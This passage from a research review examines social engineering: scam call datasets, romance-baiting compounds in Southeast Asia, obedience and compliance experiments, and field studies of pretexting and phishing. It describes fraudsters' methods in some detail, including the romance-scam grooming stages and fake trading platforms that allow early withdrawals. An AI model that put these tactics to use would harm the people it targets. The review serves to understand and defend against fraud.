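The recordings are useful because the scammers in them were real. But the baiters acted exaggerated characters, dragged the calls out and chose which ones to publish, so the recordings are better evidence of how scammers work than of how victims respond.

*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection, but a large language model wrote its calls, originally for an earlier dataset. It labels 35,340 scammer utterances in 5,645 Chinese calls. About 24 per cent of the utterances build trust, 27 per cent apply psychological pressure and 31 per cent seek information. These percentages show what such a model produces when asked for a scam, rather than how criminals talk. The scammer speaks about 6 times per call, against about 45 times in the scam-baiting recordings, although baiters prolong their calls on purpose. Lee and colleagues built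 the collection to develop software that forecasts harm during a call, and it may serve that purpose well.

### Trust that comes from a role

None of these records has a comparison group. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson came closer in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers* by making the calls themselves, to 186 students who had agreed to receive a scam call at some point in the next three months. When the caller claimed to be from the registrar's office, 44 per cent of the students gave the information requested, compared with 35 per cent for the IT office and 6 per cent for the parking office. The parking office's rate was probably so low because many students had no car.

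The callers asked for different information under different pretexts, which accounts for some of the gap. After Harris and colleagues adjusted for this, the odds of success were still about three times as high for the registrar as for the parking office, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 7.6. Students' willingness to trust the caller depended partly on whether the office had a plausible reason to contact them.

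A role seems to earn trust only for requests that fit it. Callers got an email address from 33 of the 44 students they asked for one, but a Social Security number from only one of 58. Armstrong, Jones and Siami Namin found something similar in *How Perceptions of Caller Honesty Vary During Vishing Attacks*, in which people read descriptions of voice phishing conversations. Readers first assumed the caller was honest, as truth-default theory predicts, and the kind of request then affected how honest they thought the caller was.

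The callers in Harris and colleagues' experiment prepared the student for the request with lines meant to build rapport, by asking for help, or to cause alarm. Harris and colleagues didn't report success rates for each line, so their results don't show whether rapport added anything to the effect of the caller's role.

### Inside romance-baiting operations

In romance-baiting, a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. It descends partly from older romance frauds, which Monica Whitty described in a 2013 stage model based on interviews with victims. In her model, a person looking for an ideal partner comes across an ideal profile, and the scammer then grooms them until they trust him. Next comes the "sting", usually a request for money to deal with a supposed crisis. If the victim pays, more requests follow. Some victims also suffer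 sexual abuse online or a second fraud. Because the model is based on people who were drawn in, it can't show why other targets walked away.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. These compounds are guarded sites where criminal syndicates house and control their workers. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom traffickers had forced into the work. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The team also interviewed five victims found through a Chinese peer-support group.

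For safety, the interviewers took field notes during and just after each conversation instead of recording it. Two researchers then sorted the notes into themes. They coded some of the same interviews independently and agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Gressel and colleagues call the three stages of the scam Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of people, often through dating profiles or messages that seem to have gone to the wrong number. Within the first few conversations they must learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investing experience. A Malaysian trafficking victim said the team used this information to decide whether to keep pursuing the target.

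The team screens for people who have money, which it infers from their work and way of life, and who seem open to manipulation because they are lonely, reply eagerly or show little scepticism. Workers drop anyone who has little money, rarely answers, keeps expressing doubts or doesn't warm to them. They move promising targets to an encrypted app, where the dating site can no longer detect the fraud, and say the move is for privacy. One worker said his team also persuaded targets to delete their dating apps, supposedly to show that the relationship was serious but actually because the team would soon change its accounts on those apps.

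The Line lasts for weeks or months. Workers message targets often enough to become part of their day, claim to share their interests and values, and invent stories about their own past. The persona is usually attractive, wealthy and self-made. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. Her team chose that industry because most men wouldn't ask about the details, and because it made her seem like she didn't need their money.

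Workers learn from the scammers' playbook how to show interest and affection. They compliment details of a target's profile so that the target feels noticed. They ask about meals and bedtimes, which reveals the target's routine, and turn their concern into gentle instructions, which gets the target used to doing as they say. They tell a sad story about their past and sympathize with the target's troubles. They also describe a future together, down to the cars the couple will own. They bring up money gradually, by hinting that the persona invests well and could teach the target.

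These chats closely match the theory of rapport. The daily messages provide attention, the compliments and sympathy provide warmth, and the exchange of life stories moves from superficial to intimate, as Altman and Taylor described. Texting probably makes coordination easier, even for a worker who may be handling dozens of conversations from a script. A pause to look something up seems natural, nobody hears a flat or bored voice, and the worker can check what the team has learned about the target's hobbies and schedule. Several workers can also share one persona.

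In the Sinker, a senior specialist takes over and persuades the victim to put money into a fake trading platform. One insider had heard that a copy of such a platform costs little more than $200. The victim makes small gains at first and can often withdraw real money. The platform then shows impressive profits, and the scammer presses for larger, more urgent investments. When the victim tries to withdraw this money, the platform requires invented fees, freezes the account or shows an error. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

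The early withdrawal is persuasive because it looks like a test that the platform has passed. Suppose a cautious person thinks it equally likely that a platform is honest or fraudulent. She believes that an honest platform always pays out and that a fraudulent one does so only 1 time in 20. After a successful withdrawal, she should put the chance that the platform is honest at

1 ÷ (1 + 0.05) = 95 per cent

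But if fraudulent platforms pay small withdrawals 9 times in 10, the correct figure is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or 53 per cent, and she has learned almost nothing from the test. Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about how fraudsters behave, and they can exploit that mistake for only a few hundred dollars.

One victim's account shows how the scammers handle doubt. The victim thought the investments were risky and refused for a long time, including when the scammer offered to help them make money. The scammer praised the victim's caution and apologised for any discomfort. He then suggested that the victim help manage his account instead and decide how much to invest, and said that earning a little was fine. After that he began to talk about moving to the same city and building a life together. The victim remembered falling into the trap gradually.

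Most of the workers only build trust. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing figures that human resources staff confirmed. About 260 people in the division, or 87 per cent, worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 40 or so handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and technical work. Gressel and colleagues apply the 87 per cent to scam labour in general, which is a broad claim to base on one division. The evidence that different workers build trust and take the money is broader, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs. One worker said she passed on the account once the relationship seemed stable and didn't know how her colleagues then took the money.

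These interviews are the best inside view researchers have, but they have the weaknesses of any account from memory. Trafficking survivors described traumatic events, sometimes through an interpreter, and had reason to play down their own part. Managers and AI specialists may have exaggerated their organisation's skill. The team interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable, so those still trapped in the compounds are missing. Workers also have clearer memories of the targets who stayed in touch than of the many who never replied. Nobody in the study counted how many first messages it took to produce one victim, so the interviews show what scammers believe works but not how often it succeeds.

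### One call or many weeks

A caller who poses as a bank employee relies mainly on the target's existing trust in the bank, so he only has to seem like someone who works there. A pleasant manner helps him keep the target on the line, but it matters less than the role, which also limits what he can ask for.

The persona in a romance-baiting scam starts with no institution behind it. The target comes to trust it over weeks in which the scammer replies every day, remembers the target's troubles and perhaps pays out a profit. This trust can lead the target to agree to requests that no claimed role would justify, such as putting their savings into an unfamiliar platform.

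A target can check a caller's claimed role. At the DEF CON competition, one employee refused to say anything after failing to find the caller in the staff directory, and another looked up the caller's supposed employer and found that it was fake. But someone in an online romance has no such directory to check. Friends or relatives might raise doubts, but by then the target has often moved to a private app and come to confide in the scammer.

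Scammers also handle suspicion differently when they have more time. On the phone, a scammer has to stop the target from thinking, so he hurries them, talks over their questions or threatens them. Over several weeks, he can agree that caution is wise and wait. But waiting takes labour, which is why the compounds screen targets so early and drop them so readily.

Some phone scams fall between the two. Wood and colleagues found calls in which the scammer and the baiter already knew each other from earlier conversations, so the fraud had run over several days. Many callers in the Social Security scams asked roughly how much money the target had in the bank. Wood and colleagues believe the callers used the answer to decide how much effort to put into the target. The callers often passed wealthier targets to more senior scammers, as the compounds do.

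## Psychology experiments on authority and compliance

Recorded calls and insiders' accounts show how attackers behave, but they seldom show whether a title or a favour changed anyone's answer. Psychologists test this by making the same request in different ways and counting how many people comply. The usual claims about authority in social engineering are based on experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, and later researchers have checked most of them.

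### Milgram's obedience experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. Each participant played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on pairs of words. The experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for every mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version, the learner sat in the next room, cried out as the voltage rose, demanded to leave and eventually went silent. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used four set replies, starting with a polite request to continue and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on".

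In this version, 25 of 40 participants went all the way to 450 volts. That was 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted after reading the plan, according to *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014). The better-known figure of 65 per cent comes from two other versions, in each of which 26 of 40 people reached the end. Milgram ran 23 versions in all, and the results varied widely.

| What Milgram changed | Participants who obeyed to 450 volts |
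|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Nothing (standard version) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The experimenter left and the participant followed recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| The participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
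| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6 per cent obeyed. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Obedience was reliably lower when the experimenter was absent, when he let the participant choose the voltage, when two experimenters disagreed and when fellow teachers refused. It was also lower the closer the participant was to the learner, physically or personally.

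The prestige of the setting made no reliable difference, although textbooks often say it did. When Milgram repeated the experiment in a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people obeyed. Writers usually compare this with the 25 who obeyed at Yale and credit the university's prestige, but those 25 took part in a different version. In the Bridgeport version, the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start. Milgram had run that version twice at Yale with different actors, and 26 people obeyed the first time and 20 the second. Changing the actors made about as much difference as leaving Yale, and with groups of 40, chance alone could produce either gap.

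Milgram's participants obeyed less when the experimenter left the room, but this finding may not fully apply to attackers who claim authority by telephone. The participants could hear the apparent effects of what they were doing. A help-desk worker who resets a password for an impostor doesn't know that she is harming anyone, so the caller has much less reluctance to overcome.

### Later checks on Milgram

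Ethics committees would no longer approve Milgram's full experiment, because it left many participants visibly distressed. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped at 150 volts, the point where the learner first protests. In his basic condition, 70 per cent of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent. Of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, 79 per cent continued to the end. If the same share of Burger's willing participants had continued to 450 volts, his full obedience rate would have been about 55 per cent, against Milgram's 65.

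Alan Elms, who had been Milgram's assistant, questioned how far this counted as a replication (Elms, 2009). His doubt was reasonable, because the estimate assumes that people who pass 150 volts today are as likely to continue as people were in 1961. Participants in the short version never hear the screaming and silence that come after that point.

Burger also ran a condition in which another supposed participant refused early on. As Miller points out in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, this didn't significantly reduce obedience, whereas refusals by fellow teachers had cut obedience to 4 in 40 in Milgram's study. The results are less contradictory than they look, because Milgram used two refusers and his participants had many more switches at which to change their minds. Burger's result is therefore weak evidence that a dissenting colleague makes no difference.

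Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues found higher obedience in a 2015 replication than Milgram did in his original experiment, but they used weaker shocks, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* Together, the replications make it hard to dismiss Milgram's result as a product of the early 1960s.

Doubts about how Milgram ran his sessions are more serious. The writer Gina Perry spent four years on his archive and, according to the sociologist Augustine Brannigan's review of her work, listened to 140 recordings of the experiments. She reported that the experimenter often went well beyond his four scripted replies to keep people going, and that some participants suspected the shocks were fake. If she is right, the figures partly reflect persistent persuasion, which makes them weaker evidence of obedience to a simple order but perhaps a better guide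 to voice phishing, where the caller also argues.

### Did participants obey or agree?

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. The psychologists Alex Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue instead that participants identified with the experimenter and believed in the science. PsyPost's *Human obedience* (2012) summarises an essay in which they say that people who do terrible things under instruction act with some enthusiasm.

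Their evidence includes a study in which they and a colleague asked social psychologists and students to rate how strongly participants in 15 of Milgram's versions would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. These ratings tracked the obedience rates. Burger also later reported that nobody in his replication continued after hearing the experimenter's fourth reply, the only one that was plainly an order. The second reply, which says that the experiment requires the participant to go on, was much more effective. This is suggestive, but only people who had already balked three times heard the fourth reply, so they may have been about to quit anyway.

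In *Shock treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015), actors immersed themselves in a character and then went through Milgram's procedure up to the maximum shock. Those who identified more with the experimenter went further. Whether this also holds for people who aren't playing a part is an open question.

The two accounts suggest that different pretexts would work best. If Milgram is right, an attacker mainly needs to seem to hold a position of authority, so that the target can leave responsibility to him. If Haslam and Reicher are right, he needs a purpose that the target shares, such as protecting customers from fraud. The voice phishing calls that Jones and colleagues collected fit the second account better, since callers usually claimed to represent a reputable institution and seldom claimed power over the target. But callers might also avoid posing as someone's boss because people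 know their boss's voice.

### The nurses and the unknown doctor

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment that closely resembles voice phishing. According to Simply Psychology's teaching page *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, calling himself Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, although the label set a daily maximum of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a harmless placebo, and an observer on the ward stopped the nurse before she could give it.

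Hospital rules forbade nurses to give medicine on a telephone order, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give it, and only one asked who the caller, Dr Smith, was. Interviewed afterwards, about half of those who complied said they hadn't noticed the overdose, and the others had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. Doctors and nurses broke the rule so routinely that another telephone order gave no warning.

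Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work. They called 18 nurses, used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, ordered an overdose of the familiar drug Valium and left the nurses free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give it. The samples are small, but the difference between the two studies is much too large to attribute to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for compliance runs from 77 to nearly 100 per cent for Hofling's nurses and from 1 to 35 per cent for Rank and Jacobson's.

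Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The doctor's familiar name probably didn't cause the fall in compliance, since a known name should make an order more believable. Knowledge of the drug and the chance to ask someone are more likely causes.

Knowledge lets a target judge the request itself instead of the person making it. Hofling's nurses could see the maximum dose on the label, but they had never heard of the drug, so they could easily suppose that the doctor knew something they didn't. A nurse who gives Valium every week knows what too much of it does. This knowledge protects people only when the request itself looks wrong, as an overdose does. The password reset at the furniture company was more like a normal dose of a familiar drug. The woman on the help desk knew all about resets, but that knowledge couldn't help her recognize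 this caller as a fraud. She would have needed to ask someone or check who he was.

Asking colleagues has limits too. In a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, 48 hospital teams went through a simulated emergency with a child, in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it, although every member had colleagues in the room. Teams followed the order more often when their members challenged one another poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. Colleagues seem to help mainly when they feel free to give a second opinion.

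### Uniforms, and what people think they would do

In *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), Leonard Bickman tested whether a uniform would make people follow orders that the wearer had no authority to give. An experimenter dressed as a guard, a milkman or a civilian stopped people in the street and told them to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime or move away from a bus stop. More people complied with the guard than with the other two. In a second experiment, people were as willing to give the dime when the guard couldn't see whether they did. Bickman concluded that they weren't afraid of him and probably thought he had a right to ask.

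Popular accounts give very different figures for this study. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) reports that 38 per cent complied with the guard and 19 per cent with the civilian, while Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge* gives 89 and 33 per cent for the dime request alone. Both show more compliance with the guard, and a 1984 experiment by Brad Bushman also found that a firefighter's uniform increased compliance.

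When Bickman described the situation to students in questionnaires, they didn't think that the guard had more power or legitimacy than the milkman. People have also been wrong about their own obedience. Hofling's team gave the Astroten scenario on paper to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is loose because most were students and none was on the phone with an impatient doctor, but the gap between their answers and what nurses did in the experiment is very large. In 2025, Mazzocco and colleagues asked 414 adults online to predict what they would do in Milgram's experiment. They expected to obey far less than his participants had, and less than other people would. Telling half of them about the 65 per cent result didn't significantly change what they predicted for themselves. Staff who hear in training how often others fall for a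 pretext may likewise still expect to resist one themselves.

### Favours, sequences of requests and reasons

Regan's cola experiment is the usual evidence for reciprocity. Participants who had received a cola from his assistant bought about twice as many raffle tickets from the assistant as those who had received nothing. The colas had less effect when the experimenter handed them out, so a better mood alone doesn't explain the result.

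The best later evidence that people return favours comes from surveys like the one that included a $5 cheque. According to Simply Psychology's *Compliance Techniques in Psychology*, enclosing a small gift with a mailed questionnaire raises the response rate by nearly 20 percentage points. The effect is dependable, but respondents gave only a few minutes of their time and no confidential information. Attackers don't seem to use this tactic much, since few of the callers in Jones and colleagues' collection did the target a favour.

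The evidence on commitment is more complicated. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives and asked them to let several men into their homes to list every household product. According to Dolinski's *Techniques of Social Influence* (2016), about 22 per cent agreed when this was the first request, compared with 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier. Among women who had only heard about the organisation in an earlier call, 28 per cent agreed, so familiarity explains little of the gain.

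In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large road-safety billboard in front of their house. Only 17 per cent agreed when asked directly, but 76 per cent did if they had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. The second request came from a different person who had no apparent connection to the first. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. An attacker could use it over several calls, each in a different voice.

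Later results have been much weaker, and meta-analyses find small effects on average. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports direct replications in Poland and Ukraine. The technique worked in Ukraine but not Poland in 2003, and it had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

The usual explanation for the foot-in-the-door effect is that people who grant a small request without pressure or payment come to see themselves as helpful, and so are more likely to grant a larger one. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues tested this in 1979 by asking people for a 25-minute interview. When asked directly, 45 per cent agreed. After an unpaid five-minute interview, 64 per cent agreed, but after a five-minute interview for $1.50, only 33 per cent did, presumably because they attributed their earlier help to the money. An employee who answers a caller's harmless first question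 can likewise attribute her help to her job. If the theory is right, the technique should work less well on help-desk staff than on housewives. The attacker would still gain from the small request, because the employee's answer may give him the jargon he needs for the next call.

The opposite sequence, a large request followed by a smaller one, has held up better. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. All of them refused. When the experimenters then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who heard only the zoo request. Cialdini explained this as reciprocity, because the person asking has made a concession and the other feels obliged to make one too. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment at the University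 of Cologne in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* They approached 410 people and got almost the same pattern, according to their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*. This door-in-the-face technique suits a single conversation because the same person has to make both requests. In another of Cialdini's experiments, it failed when a second person made the smaller one. It is riskier for an impostor than for a charity, because an outrageous first request may make the target suspicious.

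In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published the best-known experiment on how giving a reason affects compliance. They approached people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first with five pages. When they gave no reason, 9 of 15 people agreed. When they gave the empty reason that they had to make copies, 14 of 15 agreed. A real reason, that they were in a rush, worked about as well. The empty reason made no difference when they asked to go first with 20 pages. Only 6 of 25 people agreed, the same as with no reason, while 10 of 24 agreed when given the real one. Popular accounts often leave out the 20-page result and conclude that any reason will do.

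The empty reason worked only for a small favour, and the evidence for that is five more people agreeing, in groups of 15. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people were less willing to give way when the reason was something the person asking could have controlled, which suggests that they listen to the reason. A request to change a supplier's bank details is more like asking to copy 20 pages than five, so a pretext for it has to make sense.

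### From the laboratory to the workplace

Milgram's participants did an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar room, with no rule book and usually nobody to ask. Employees have procedures and colleagues, and Rank and Jacobson's result suggests that these can make a great difference. But employees also have to keep working with the people they refuse, whereas Milgram's participants would never see the experimenter again. Hofling's nurses knew what it was like to annoy a doctor. A laboratory experiment can't show which of these influences is stronger in a particular office. That may depend on what happened to the last person who questioned a manager.

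These experiments also didn't test whether people can spot an impostor. Milgram's experimenter really did run the session, and Langer's colleagues really did want to use the photocopier. Participants only had to decide whether to comply, while the target of a pretext must also work out whether the caller is who he claims to be. Compliance rates from these experiments therefore can't predict how many employees would fall for a fraud. Experiments in which researchers lie to employees at work, for example to get their office keys, are more like real pretexting.

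| Effect | Original result | Later result | For a deceptive request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from an authority who is present | Milgram: 25 of 40 obeyed fully | Burger: 70% passed 150 volts, against 82.5% for Milgram | Strong in person, weaker from a distance or when colleagues refuse |
| Orders from an authority by telephone | Hofling: 21 of 22 nurses complied | Rank and Jacobson: 2 of 18 | Works best on people who can't judge the request and have nobody to ask |
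| Uniform | Bickman: more people complied with a guard | Bushman: similar with a firefighter's uniform | Clothes can earn compliance outside the wearer's proper role |
| Favour first | Regan: about twice as many tickets sold | Gifts raise survey responses by nearly 20 points | Dependable for small requests, untested here for secrets or money |
| Small request first | Freedman and Fraser: 53% against 22% | No significant effect in Poland or Ukraine in 2013 | May do more to gather information than to create commitment |
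| Large request first | Cialdini: 50% against 17% | Genschow and colleagues: almost the same pattern | Needs one caller, and the first request may raise suspicion |
| Empty reason | Langer: 14 of 15 against 9 of 15 for five pages, no gain for 20 | Folkes: the content of the reason matters | Costly requests need a story that makes sense |

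## Field experiments in which researchers posed as attackers

In a field experiment on social engineering, researchers lie about who they are to people at work or at university, ask them for something, and record how many comply.

### Asking for keys in person

A team at the University of Twente in the Netherlands sent 31 people to the offices of 118 university employees to ask for their office keys. The visitors followed a script, and half of them added an authority cue. Before the visits, the team gave a randomly chosen half of the employees a leaflet on social engineering and a small reminder to keep. Among employees who got no warning, 62.5 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 37.0 per cent of those who were warned.

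The warning probably helped, but with about 59 people in each group, the experiment measured its effect only roughly. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 43 percentage points. More than a third of the employees who were warned still gave a stranger their key.

The authority cue made no significant difference. One possible reason is that someone who asks for a key inside a university building already seems entitled to it, so an extra sign of rank adds little. But an experiment this small would probably have missed an effect of ten percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that authority doesn't matter.

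Few people expect to comply with an attacker's requests. In a Dutch survey reported by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, only 3 per cent of academic researchers said they would hand a stranger their office key, and none said they would install software for an unknown caller.

### Installing a caller's software

The Twente team also tested that request, as Bullée, Montoya and colleagues describe in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*. Four students phoned 48 researchers in one building, told each that their computer was sending spam, and offered to fix it immediately with a program from a website. Criminals have used much the same pretext since 2008, usually claiming to be from Microsoft. Employees counted as complying if they downloaded and ran the program.

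The team had sent some departments a leaflet and a card holder with a printed reminder two weeks before the calls, and had sent others the same items one week before. Of the people who got no warning, 12 of 26 complied (46.2 per cent), compared with 1 of 11 warned one week earlier (9.1 per cent) and 6 of 11 warned two weeks earlier (54.6 per cent). Bullée and colleagues concluded that awareness campaigns work only in the short term.

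Groups of 11 are too small to support much of a conclusion. The team calculated that if the warning had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 12 in 26 and 1 in 11 would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. With Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for groups this small, the figure is about 6 in 100.

The team also reclassified anyone who didn't recall receiving the material as unwarned, which is why that group is so large. People who remember a security leaflet may be more careful to begin with, which may partly explain the good result after one week. It can't fully explain it, though, because the people warned two weeks earlier also remembered the material, and they complied at least as often as the unwarned.

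### Which parts of a phone pretext matter

The Twente callers all told the same story, so their results can't show which parts of it worked. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) varied the story they used in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*. They randomly divided 3,000 staff at Arizona State University into ten groups of 300. Over one working week in March 2017, an automatic dialler called the staff's work phones and played each group a different version of a recorded message.

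Some versions claimed to come from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, and mentioned a lawsuit or an unclaimed refund. Others claimed to come from a university payroll office and mentioned withheld pay or a bonus. The team also varied the displayed area code and the voice, which could be synthetic or human, male or female, American or Indian. Every message asked the listener to press a key to continue and then to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. For safety, the system recorded only that someone had pressed a key, not which one.

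Some people may have entered false digits, so Tu and colleagues counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered digits and didn't say afterwards that the message had failed to convince them. This group included 111 people, or 3.7 per cent of those called. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rate among people who heard the message must have been considerably higher.

The organisation the caller claimed to represent mattered most. The payroll messages tricked 39 of 600 people, while comparable IRS messages tricked 3 of 600. The two sets of calls displayed different area codes, but a gap remained when both used a local number. In that comparison, the IRS message about a lawsuit tricked 6 of 300 people and the payroll message about withheld pay tricked 21 of 300.

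A short survey at the end of the call helps explain this. Most people who doubted the IRS messages said they knew the IRS didn't make such calls, which had been in the news for years. People who believed the payroll messages mostly gave reasons related to the story, such as wanting to be paid. Two who doubted a payroll message said a real payroll office would have asked for the whole number. Asking for too little may therefore make a pretext less believable, although only 44 people recorded an answer.

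Threats worked no better than rewards. They tricked 23 of 600 people and 19 of 600 respectively.

Tu and colleagues say in their abstract that a forged caller ID had a significant effect, but their test doesn't support this. The university's telephone department added a directory entry so that phones would display the name of the invented payroll office, but the number itself wasn't forged. The message tricked 31 of 300 people with the name displayed and 21 of 300 without it. The 95 per cent interval for the effect runs from about 1 percentage point fewer people tricked to about 8 points more, so the name may have had no effect. In the lawsuit calls, a toll-free number worked significantly better than a Washington one, but the counts were only 12 and 2. Forged caller ID may still matter a great deal. Three people who believed the payroll calls said the number had looked like the university's,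 although none of the numbers belonged to it.

### A gift before the question

In *Trick with treat*, Happ, Melzer and Steffgen (2016) tested whether people would reciprocate a gift by revealing their password. Seven student interviewers approached 1,208 people in three towns in Luxembourg for a two-minute university survey about computers, which included a request for the person's password. Everyone received chocolates in Easter wrapping, either at the start, just before the password question or, in the control group, at the end.

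In the control group, 29.8 per cent revealed a password, compared with 39.9 per cent of people who got the chocolates at the start and 47.9 per cent of those who got them just before the question. After adjusting for age, gender and password habits, Happ and colleagues found that a gift just before the question about doubled the odds of revealing a password. The effect of the early gift was smaller and could have been due to chance.

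These percentages cover only the 724 people who said afterwards that they had told the truth. Leaving the rest out is risky, because the gift may also have affected how many people lied or admitted it. Melzer and Steffgen (2016) give the original group sizes in *Social Engineering by Chocolate*, a set of slides about the experiment. Counting everyone in each group, about 18 per cent of the control group, 25 per cent of those with an early gift and 27 per cent of those with a late one revealed a password and later said it was real. The gift still seems to make people more likely to reveal a password, but its timing hardly matters.

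Nobody tested the passwords, and the interviewers didn't ask people whether they had felt obliged to return a favour. Even so, nearly a third of the people in the control group who said they had been truthful gave a stranger their password before receiving anything, presumably because a university survey seemed a good enough reason to ask.

### Emails that seem to come from a friend

The best-known email experiment took place in 2005 at Indiana University. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues used social network data to find out which students were friends. They then sent students a message with a link to a page outside the university's site that asked for their university password. The page checked each password against the university's login system without storing it, so the team knew which were genuine.

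Some students got the message with a friend's name and address as the sender, and others got it from an invented person with a university address. Of the 487 students who got the friend's version, 349 (72 per cent) gave their real passwords, compared with 15 of the 94 (16 per cent) who got the invented person's.

Because only the sender differed, the experiment is unusually good evidence that a familiar name makes people less wary. Many students who logged in saw a false notice that the server was busy, then came back later and entered their password again. In another version, a programming error made the message look as if the recipient had written it, and 139 of 260 students still gave their passwords.

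The figure of 72 per cent applies to students aged 18 to 24 at a time when social networks were new. The team chose them partly for how much they had made public about themselves. Many didn't know that anyone could forge a sender's address, and some were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts.

Strangers can also succeed by using a channel that people associate with friends. Zinaida Benenson, Freya Gassmann and Robert Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a message from an invented person with a link to party photographs. According to their abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced, 20 per cent clicked when the message came by email and 42.5 per cent when it came by Facebook (Schneier (2017), in *Spear Phishing Attacks*). About a third of those who gave a reason mentioned curiosity, and 27 per cent said the message fitted what they expected.

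### Comparing persuasion principles

In *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014) sent more than 2,600 people phishing messages that used different persuasion techniques. Messages that relied on an invented shared past worked less well. This makes sense for reciprocity and commitment, which depend on something the target has already received or done. The interviewers in Luxembourg actually gave people chocolates, whereas a phisher who mentions an imaginary favour gives the recipient a reason to doubt him.

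Messages that left people feeling free to choose worked better. Sommestad and Karlzén describe what appears to be the same experiment in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*. They report that messages based on liking and on scarcity each succeeded with about one recipient in ten, and that authority was less effective than other techniques.

The principles ranked differently in larger experiments. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (Williams, Hinds and Joinson, 2018) analysed nine simulated spear-phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees over six weeks. Raters judged how far each email used authority and urgency, and employees were more likely to click on emails with authority cues. In another simulation, with 56,000 staff of a multinational financial firm, social proof worked best, followed by authority and then scarcity (*Social Engineering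 and Organisational Dependencies in Phishing Attacks*).

Experiments like these have tens of thousands of recipients but very few messages, nine in one case and five in the other. Suppose that five of nine emails use authority, and that all nine would normally get 10 per cent of people to click. One of the five happens to mention something the staff are waiting for, and gets 30 per cent instead. The emails with authority will then average 14 per cent and the others 10. With 62,000 recipients, this difference will look very reliable, although authority contributed nothing. To learn whether a principle works, researchers need many messages that use it and many that don't, as well as many people.

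### Premise alignment

Across the 48 papers in Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis, an average of 21 per cent of recipients did what the phishing email asked, but results varied widely. In one experiment, a credit card scam deceived 0.3 per cent of targets, while a message about course registration deceived 37 per cent. Chance differences in who was sampled explained almost none of the variation between results.

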